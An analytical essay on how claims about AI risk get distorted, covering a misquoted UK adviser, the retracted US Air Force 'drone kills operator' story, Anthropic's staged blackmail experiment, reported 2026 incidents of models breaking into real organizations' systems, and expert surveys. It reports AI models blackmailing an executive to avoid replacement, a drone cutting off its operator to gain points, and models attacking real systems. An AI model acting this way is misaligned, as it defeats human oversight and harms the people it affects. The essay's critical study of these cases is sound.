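An accurate quote can also mislead. On 5 June 2023 Matt Clifford, an AI adviser to the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, gave an interview to the TV channel TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), a news agency report, quotes him at length. He was talking about biological weapons and cyberattacks when he said that AI could create threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans". He based this on how capable he expected models to be in two years.

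Clifford made two other statements that later writers confused with this one. He placed the forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". When the interviewer asked for the percentage chance that AI could wipe out humanity, he answered, "I think it is not zero."

LBC's *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) printed the same agency report, but its highlighted quote replaced Clifford's words "not all humans" with an ellipsis. The full sentence appeared further down. The headline of Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor* presented the bullish end of the range as Clifford's own forecast. Global Player's *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'*, a podcast description, merged the statements into a warning that AI could overtake human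 intelligence and kill many people within two years.

The technology site Verdict both overstated and understated the risk in the same article. It opened by suggesting that society might have just two years to save the world from AI. A few paragraphs later, it reported that Clifford saw a "zero" percentage chance of AI wiping out humanity. Verdict had dropped the word "not", which turned his refusal to rule out extinction into a claim that it would not happen.

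According to the engineering institution IET, Clifford later said that headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views. Several of them did go beyond the interview. But the agency's own headline, that AI could help produce killer weapons within two years, is a fair summary of what he said. It is even milder than his remark that people could use AI "today" to create new recipes for biological weapons.

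He sounded calmer that November. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that AI was "not a doom and gloom story" and that the misuse risk from the models of the day was "relatively low". He may have changed his mind since June, or he may have thought that a recipe was only a small part of what an attacker would need.

Even the full interview contains little that a reader could test. "Not zero" could mean a chance of one in a million or one in two. Clifford's two-year claim was about what AI would make possible, so it could have been correct even if nobody had used AI to kill anyone by June 2025. A reader who remembered only the headline might think his prediction had failed and trust the next warning less.

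### The drone that "killed" its operator

A few days before Clifford's interview, a more dramatic story spread from a military conference. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London in late May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater, editors of the society's magazine, summarized his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the *Terminator* films.

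According to the summary, Hamilton described a "simulated test" of a drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for each site but needed permission from a human operator, who sometimes refused. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "killed the operator" because the operator was keeping it from its objective. In this account, the Air Force then trained the drone not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to control it.

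The talk drew wide attention only after people on Twitter found the summary. 98.7 The River's *It Looks Like the Machines Are Already Taking Over* (2023), published on the radio station's website, credits a user named Armand Domalewski and calls the episode an "incident". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes a tweet that hundreds of people shared. The tweet's text said the Air Force had trained an AI drone and the AI "started attacking the human operators", while the word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot.

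Vice revised *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* overnight, according to the article's update notes. On the evening of 1 June, editors put quotation marks around "Kills" to make clear that nobody had died. Shortly after midnight, they added the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation. At 7:30 a.m., they reported that Hamilton now said he "misspoke" and that the test was only a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

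An Air Force spokesperson said that people had apparently taken Hamilton's comments out of context, which would make the reporting the problem, but Hamilton blamed his own wording. His account fits the evidence better, since the summary quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation" and "We trained the system". If he said those words, the false claim began with the person best placed to know the facts, and even an accurate report of his words would have repeated it. A reporter could have avoided the error only by waiting for confirmation. Vice asked Hamilton's unit for comment but published before receiving a reply.

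The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* noted that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure computer simulation at a base in Florida. This was a reasonable ground for doubting the first denial, but it became much weaker when Hamilton himself said the Air Force had never run the experiment. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* concluded that there was no evidence for the simulation and strong evidence against it.

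### What the story is worth without the event

After retracting his account of the event, Hamilton still said, in a statement that Air Force Times also carried, that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realize that "this is a plausible outcome".

Invented numbers make his reasoning easier to check. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator would forbid attacks on three of them. The drone's score depends on what it does and on the rules for firing:

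| Drone's action | It may fire unless the operator says no | Same rule, minus 5 points for killing the operator | It may fire only if the operator says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator first | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the drone gains three points by silencing the operator. The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone can still gain as much by destroying the tower. Hamilton's story follows this sequence, so the scenario is coherent.

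Killing the operator wouldn't help a drone that needs a "yes" before each attack, because a dead operator can't approve anything. The Royal Aeronautical Society's summary says that the human gave the final "go/no go", which could mean either that the drone needed approval or that it could attack unless told not to. The War Zone asked whether a drone that needed approval would have to rewrite its own rules before it could fire without permission. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks altogether.

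*Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, discusses a different lesson drawn by the technology site TechCrunch. TechCrunch argued that people should fear careless designers rather than a superintelligent machine. If a trainer gives a dog treats for biting villains and never shows it anyone else, the dog learns to bite everyone. But a careless scoring rule also causes the danger in Hamilton's scenario, so TechCrunch disagrees with the alarming headlines mostly about who is to blame, and much less about whether such a system could go wrong.

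The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a drone with this scoring rule and the freedom to fire without approval would have an incentive to cut off its operator. It doesn't show whether a real system would discover that strategy during training, or whether anyone builds drones this way. An actual simulation would have answered the first question for at least one system.

A reader who became more worried because they believed the test had happened should drop that added worry. Concern based on the argument can remain if the reader finds its assumptions realistic. Hamilton's opinion is also some evidence, since his job was testing autonomous aircraft, though he had just misdescribed what his own service had done.

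The retraction can also mislead people if they take it as evidence that such a drone would be safe. The Air Force said only that there had been no test, not that a drone had been tested and had obeyed.

### Anthropic's staged blackmail test

Hamilton's drone test never took place, but in 2025 Anthropic published a real experiment that resembled it, with an office email assistant in place of the drone. *Agentic misalignment* describes how Anthropic's researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails. A model could learn from them that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair.

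The researchers deliberately made the alternatives to blackmail look useless. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would share his views. In the main version, the researchers had told the model to promote American interests, a goal the company was abandoning.

The researchers ran each model through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, and its GPT-4o in 15 percent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did in this version. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

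Anthropic first reported the blackmail behaviour in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, reads like news about a real engineer. The first line of the article's summary calls it a "fictional test", but many people would have seen only the headline. A month later Fortune (2025), which had published Nolan's article, described the experiment as "highly engineered". eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* reported the results but overstated them in its headline, since Llama 4 Maverick did not resort to blackmail until the researchers changed its instructions.

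Specialists' shorthand can cause the same confusion. In a more artificial version of the test, a model could cancel an emergency call that would have saved Kyle's life. The software developer Willison wrote on his blog that GPT-4.5 "decided to murder Kyle" in some runs. His readers knew that Kyle was fictional, but anyone who quoted only those words would seem to be reporting a real killing.

The blackmail result came up in the US Congress in June 2025. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said no, because the company publishes such research. Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. The blogger agreed there was no need to worry yet, but noted that publishing research doesn't explain why.

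A better answer would have separated two quantities:

blackmail cases ≈ number of uses × share that resemble the test × blackmail rate in the test

Anthropic measured only the last one. If a model with a 96 percent rate met a situation like Kyle's once in every million uses, it would blackmail someone about 96 times in 100 million uses, though the risk in any single use would be small. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the true share. The formula also leaves out blackmail in situations that don't resemble the test.

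To check whether the models were only playing along with an obvious fiction, Anthropic told Claude to decide first whether the situation was real. According to eWeek, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it judged real and 6.5 percent of those it judged to be a test. This suggests that the unrealistic setting did not cause the behaviour and may have reduced it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Claude sorted the runs itself and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

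The figures describe models from 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote that they believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (The Next Web, 2026). Gadget Review's headline, *Claude Learned Blackmail From Hollywood*, replaced internet text with films. The article also reported that newer models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, made no blackmail attempts in the same scenarios. Like the 96 percent rate, this zero rate describes behaviour only in one staged situation.

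When Anthropic published the experiment, it knew of no comparable behaviour in real use. Real incidents of other kinds came to light in July 2026. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, summarizes Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, the first time in April. The models were undergoing tests that should have had no internet connection. A second letter from the same office quotes Anthropic's explanation that one model had recognized that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

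## Claims about what AI experts believe

A claim that "experts think" something is harder to check than a statement by one person speaking for himself, as Matt Clifford and Colonel Hamilton did, because it describes the opinions of a whole group.

Claims about what AI experts believe carry weight because people who can't judge an AI system themselves can reasonably assume that those who build or study such systems know something about the dangers. They can also assume that many experts are less likely to be wrong than one. How far this reasoning holds depends on which experts the claim covers, what they were asked and how many replied. A researcher who trains image classifiers may know little about how governments would respond to a dangerous model. Experts who say extinction is possible don't necessarily think it is likely. If few people answer a survey, those who do may hold unusual views.

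### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes technology companies' effects on society. They said half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct because of our inability to control AI. They asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

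The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17 percent) replied. The claim is based on a question that 162 people answered, about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 percent.

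Half of the people who answered, about 81 researchers, gave a probability of 10 percent or more. Harris and Raskin got the arithmetic right but left out the number of replies and the words about disempowerment. Disempowerment includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the probability of extinction alone must be lower, though how much lower can't be determined from the answers.

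They had also picked the question with the highest median. AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" in general, and their median answer was 5 percent. It is odd that the narrower question got a higher median, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all the ways together. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story might seem more likely than a vague one.

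Later that month Harris and Raskin wrote an op-ed in the *New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They restored the words about disempowerment but introduced other errors. They attributed the result to half of more than 700 people, although only 162 had answered the question. They described the respondents as top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, but anyone with a paper at one of the conferences could have been invited. They also wrote of extinction from future AI systems in general, which was closer to the question with the 5 percent median.

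Critics can also distort the survey by dividing 162 by 4,271 to get a response rate below 4 percent. AI Impacts showed the question to only a random subset of its respondents, so the others hadn't refused to answer it. The small number of answers does make the result less precise. Even if the people who replied were typical of all the authors, the true share giving 10 percent or more could be about 8 percentage points above or below half.

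### Medians and shares above a threshold

A median of 10 percent means that at least half the respondents answered 10 percent or more and at least half answered 10 percent or less, so it doesn't show that researchers agree on 10 percent.

Accurate summaries of the same survey answers can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on which figure they use. In the 2022 survey, AI Impacts also asked how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave zero. A writer could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance, that nearly half see at least a 10 percent chance, or that a quarter see no chance at all.

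### The larger survey and its critics

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they reached 18,459 authors from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent. They put three versions of the extinction question to different respondents:

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median |
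|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% |

The odd result from 2022 appeared again with about four times as many answers to the control question, so noise is no longer a good explanation. The wording probably raises the estimate. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half of AI researchers" is the top of the range.

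The most serious objection is that 85 percent did not reply. In the version with the highest share, 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. If every non-respondent would have answered below 10 percent, the share among all the authors contacted would be only about 8 percent. If every one of them would have answered 10 percent or more, it would be about 93 percent. Neither extreme is believable. A more realistic worry is that concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, which would make the true share about 34 percent. The headline would then be wrong, but a third of the field would still be a large group.

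Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by offering payment and by saying little in the invitation about the questions. Both steps help. People can't easily avoid a survey because of its questions if they don't know what the questions are. But a researcher who knew of AI Impacts could have guessed the subject.

Experts' forecasts about AI can depend heavily on how the question is framed. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the equivalent date was 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, but the forecasts are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such framing effects and experts' poor forecasting record. They defend the survey as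 a record of what well-informed people think, rather than a reliable prediction. That defence is sound if people who quote the survey also treat it that way.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Many of the experts were therefore giving opinions on the dangers of advanced AI without having heard of one of the main arguments for expecting them. They might be more worried if they knew the argument, or they might find it weak.

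Both large surveys are also old by the standards of the field. The 2023 respondents answered before AI systems had solved any famous open problem or broken into outside companies' computers. Their views may have shifted in either direction since.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had spent four months at Anthropic and gave up his shares when he left.

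Several current employees agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes his reply on X: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He added that he personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years.

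Each of these posts combines a firsthand statement with a secondhand one:

| Person | Firsthand: own view | Secondhand: view of a group |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Anthropic and OpenAI are acting irresponsibly | "The people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the decade's end |
| Hubinger | The chance is above 10 percent within ten years | "We" believe AI could kill all humans |
| Marks | Extinction could come within a few years | "AI developers" believe their technology could cause it |

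The secondhand parts have some basis, since Coxon had worked with developers at two leading companies and could report what he had heard there. But none of the three posts gives the number of colleagues who held the view or the number who rejected it. Employees who agreed with Coxon had an obvious reason to reply to him, while those who disagreed could say nothing.

Anthropic's staff may also be unusually worried about AI. Wright (2026) recounts in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* that its founders presented the company as the voice of safety in a reckless industry. That message probably attracts people who already fear AI, so their agreement is weak evidence about what developers at Google or Meta think.

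The surveys partly support the group claim. Many AI researchers do think AI could cause extinction or something comparable, since at least half the respondents in 2023 gave it a probability of 5 percent or more. The surveys don't support the date, because none of the three extinction questions asked about a period shorter than 100 years, and Coxon's deadline was about four years away. The surveys also covered a different group, since most people who publish at AI conferences do not build frontier models.

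### How the 10 percent figure lost its owner

The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave Hubinger's estimate without his name or the ten-year period. Taken literally, a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a statement about what AI will be capable of. Hubinger's own post reads more naturally as a 10 percent chance that it *will* kill everyone.

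A smaller site gave the number to the wrong person. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. A few lines below, the article correctly credited the figure to Hubinger and gave the period as the next decade. The changed date makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10 percent total would imply only about 4.4 percent by the end of 2030:

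1 − 0.9^(4.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.044

Hubinger may not think the risk is evenly spread, but he did not say that it would all fall before 2030.

Other writers changed who held the belief. The headline of Italiano (2026), *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, replaced the people building AI with "labs" that believe AI can kill us all by 2030. A company has no single belief about extinction, and its official position may differ from its employees' opinions. The page description of Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* reported that some experts inside the laboratories "privately fear" a double-digit risk, but Hubinger had published his estimate under his own name. The word "privately" makes a public statement sound like a leaked secret, which may make it seem more credible than one man's post.

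### From X to Congress

Lawmakers responded within days. On 9 September, Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Republican Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks in a television appearance. Solender reports that dozens of lawmakers, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action by 11 September. Their proposals ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" to a pause in advanced AI development.

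The posts were only part of the cause. In July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Reuters also mentions rogue AI agents as part of the background. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the break-in when he planned a private briefing for senators on 16 September. The speakers were to be the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. This kept company interests out of the briefing. But Hinton and Tegmark are prominent critics of the industry's direction, and senators who heard only these speakers could not learn how common such views are among researchers.

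Some lawmakers also made claims about what whole groups believe. Representative Greg Landsman told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated." Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for more regulation, but the views of two chief executives don't establish what the whole industry wants, let alone what everyone wants.

A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, disagreed with Coxon and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. That is a sensible rule where speakers gain attention by exaggerating, but here it applies better to Coxon's four-year deadline than to the danger itself. Many of the researchers who answered the surveys put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Extinction within four years is a much more unusual prediction, although the word "could" leaves open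 how likely Coxon thought it was.

House Republican leaders showed little sign of urgency, and President Donald Trump said on 10 September that he did not share the fear.

### Trump's claim about who is issuing the warnings

On 14 September Trump posted repeatedly that AI risk was a hoax, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Eight days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the people warning about AI were "the very same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* page summarizes a longer version of the claim, in which the same people were also behind the "Russia hoax" and the "Ukraine hoax", Trump's names for past investigations of him. PolitiFact rated this version False because politicians of both parties have raised concerns about advanced AI, according to *Media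 Monitor* (2026), a digest of fact-checks.

Examples from the preceding two weeks include Luna and Cruz, Republicans who do not fit Trump's description. The most prominent warnings also do not come mainly from politicians. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) contrasts Trump's remarks with those of Altman and Amodei, who run the companies he said he did not want to stifle.

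Some people do warn about both climate change and AI, so it would have been true to say "some of the same people." António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has warned about both for years, and he had called for more oversight of AI less than an hour before Trump spoke.

Trump also misreported the earlier warning. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report, where it was the time left before long-term warming was expected to pass 1.5 degrees Celsius. The report did not predict that everyone would die. A forecaster's past failures are fair evidence against a new forecast, but Trump got both the forecast and the forecasters wrong, so his argument gives no reason to think AI is less dangerous.

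Coxon extended a belief to AI developers in general, which made the warning seem more authoritative, while Trump attributed it to his political opponents, which gave his supporters a reason to dismiss it. Neither audience learned how many people in the field hold the view.

### What a personal probability can tell an outsider

People in the industry call an individual's estimate of AI catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Writers often line these numbers up as though they measured the same thing:

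| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| Amodei | AI goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" | None given | 10% to 25% |
| AI authors, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament (median) | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament (median) | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

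The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which had experts debate for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions. Their views hardly converged. Hubinger's figure is more than three times the tournament experts' and applies to a much shorter period. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, so the chance he gives to everyone dying may not be higher than either.

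Wright describes such estimates of extinction risk as entirely personal guesses, without any objective calculation behind them. That is fair, and the next decade will do little to show which are more accurate, because people can compare them only if humanity survives, and survival would be weak evidence for one over another. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecaster is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. A reader who had trusted them equally would then put the chance that the second was right at about 52 percent.

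A personal probability is more precise than "could", and it shows that the speaker doesn't regard the danger as negligible. Coxon gave up his shares to resign, which is further evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

Some critics doubt the motives behind the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Companies may benefit when people think their products are enormously powerful. But Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman said in June 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, both before they helped found OpenAI that December. Marketing can't easily explain those statements, or the answers of academics who have no AI product to sell.

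Even a little trust in an alarming estimate can matter. Take a reader who would otherwise put the chance of extinction within ten years at 0.1 percent, and who gives Hubinger's 10 percent a weight of one in twenty:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

The reader's estimate rises sixfold, though it remains far below Hubinger's. Giving the same weight to anyone else's frightening number would also raise the estimate, so the reader needs a reason to give Hubinger's that weight. One reason is that he works with models the public can't use, which most commentators don't. But his number alone doesn't show whether he bases it on something he has seen in those models or on arguments that have been public for years. An outsider learns more by asking for his reasons, which other people can examine.

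One could also check how accurate the same person is on questions that resolve soon. The 2022 tournament asked whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this an average chance of 2.3 percent and AI experts 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. Across the short-term questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

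## How repetition turns one source into apparent agreement

Several articles in September 2026 reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent. A reader who counted each article as further support for it would have made the error of false independence, which means treating several reports as separate evidence when they all rest on one source.

### What a copy is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. A reader who sees several reports multiplies the odds of the claim by one likelihood ratio (LR) after another:

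odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

Each ratio has to take the earlier reports into account. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees five reports of it. Each report, taken alone, is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If five reporters investigated separately, the odds become:

(1 ÷ 9) × 3⁵ = 27, a probability of about 96 percent

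If four of them copied the first, the odds are much lower:

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 1⁴ = 1/3, a probability of 25 percent

An outlet that reprints whatever it receives would have run the story whether the claim was true or false, so its copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's estimate. If a reader mistakes copies for investigations, they might put the claim's probability at 96 percent when the evidence supports only 25 percent. That mistake adds (0.96 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.5 to their expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error, which is twice the total score of someone who always answers 50 percent.

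Many real reports are partly independent. Suppose four outlets each ask a different outside expert before repeating the first report, and each publishes 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and the five reports together raise the probability to 63 percent. If all four outlets call the same expert and get the same answer, their reports count as only one check, and the probability is 33 percent.

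Even a small suspicion of copying matters. Suppose the reader is 90 percent sure that the five reports are independent. An outlet that investigates for itself reports the claim 60 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent if it is false. Five such outlets would all report a false claim only 0.03 percent of the time, but one mistaken outlet and four copyists would do so 20 percent of the time. If the claim is false, the agreement therefore almost certainly comes from copying. The combined ratio drops from 243 to about 6:

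(0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 6.4

The reader should then put the claim at 42 percent rather than 96.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications. But copies can be hard to recognize. The paper found that when common text-comparison software measures similarity to an original report, independent reports of the same event score nearly as high as rewrites. The paper's own method looks for shared names and quotations instead. A reader can ask whether the writer did anything that could have shown the claim to be wrong, such as repeating a test or calling a witness.

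### How a medical belief gained authority

Naming sources doesn't always keep scientists from mistaking repetition for independent agreement, as Greenberg (2009) showed in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*. He studied the belief that beta amyloid, a protein associated with brain damage in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He searched 766 papers, found 242 that addressed the belief and classified the 675 citations they used. Of these, 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

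The citations favoured the belief much more heavily than the experiments did. Of the 214 citations to ten experimental papers, 94 percent went to the four most influential supporting papers, and the rest went to six papers whose results weakened or refuted the belief. The four supporting papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. In three of the other six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands of fibres.

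Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the neglect. Two of the six ignored papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones, and its researchers never cited one of the two again.

Greenberg named several ways in which citations had made the belief look better supported than it was:

| Distortion | What writers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored conflicting data | The six critical papers got 6% of the citations |
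| Amplification | Cited papers that had no data on the claim | 95% of all citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that found no beta amyloid in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became "precedes" |
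| Dead-end citation | Cited a paper that doesn't address the point | 9 of 37 citations for the claim that beta amyloid builds up first |
| Back-door invention | Cited conference abstracts as full papers | 17 citations in seven papers |

A citation path is a chain of references from one paper to another. The number of paths grows faster than the amount of evidence. If ten papers each cite the same three reviews, and all three reviews cite the same experiment, there are 30 two-step paths to that one experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 paths for the critical view.

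Greenberg then simulated a citation network in which the supportive papers also acknowledged the conflicting results, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. Eight of the nine successful grant proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health contained biased citations or invented facts, so researchers had used the distorted record to seek money to continue the same work.

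The study covers one belief, which Greenberg chose himself, so it can't show how common such cases are. He did most of the classifying, and a colleague checked 17 percent of the papers. He measured how the belief spread but ran no experiment on whether it was true. But anyone who doubts him can look up the papers, which is often impossible with an op-ed or a speech.

### ChatGPT's estimate of 97 million jobs

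In October 2025, a single estimate of AI's effect on employment appeared in an official report, op-eds, news stories and a hearing within four days. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, published on 6 October, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. The report came from Bernie Sanders's staff on the US Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, where he was the senior minority member.

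The staff asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations in O*NET, a federal database of occupations and their tasks. For each task, the model chose one of four answers about the next ten years: machines could not do it, could do it with a human involved, could do part of it, or could do all of it. "Machines" included robots as well as AI programs.

The staff then averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. The last step was a sum over all occupations:

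jobs replaced = sum of (share of workers displaced × number employed in 2023)

The total was 97 million displaced workers, including 89 percent of fast-food workers, 64 percent of accountants and 40 percent of registered nurses. The staff described how they converted task scores into displaced workers in half a sentence and gave no formula, although the total depends on this step more than any other.

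The staff also appear to have counted the same workers twice in the published table. It lists 1,574,601 lost jobs for home health aides, or 40 percent, and 973,098 for personal care aides, or 25 percent. Both lines imply a workforce of about 3.9 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one combined employment figure for the two occupations. Double counting would inflate the total by 1 to 1.6 million jobs, which is small next to 97 million. Readers can find the error only because the staff published their numbers.

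The staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represented "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively.

### From a chatbot's answer to a government finding

Sanders himself left out these limits on the day the report appeared. In a Fox News op-ed that morning, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, he wrote that he had released "a report today finding" that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost. He didn't mention ChatGPT, and he feared the number "may be an underestimate". His office did name the ChatGPT-based model in its press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, but gave the estimate as a maximum, "up to 97 million".

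Most news stories mentioned ChatGPT in the text but not in the headline. Axios' early exclusive, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, followed this pattern, as did The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*, which credited a "Senate report" at the top. The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* summarized the Axios story and changed "nearly" to "more than" in the headline, but not in the text.

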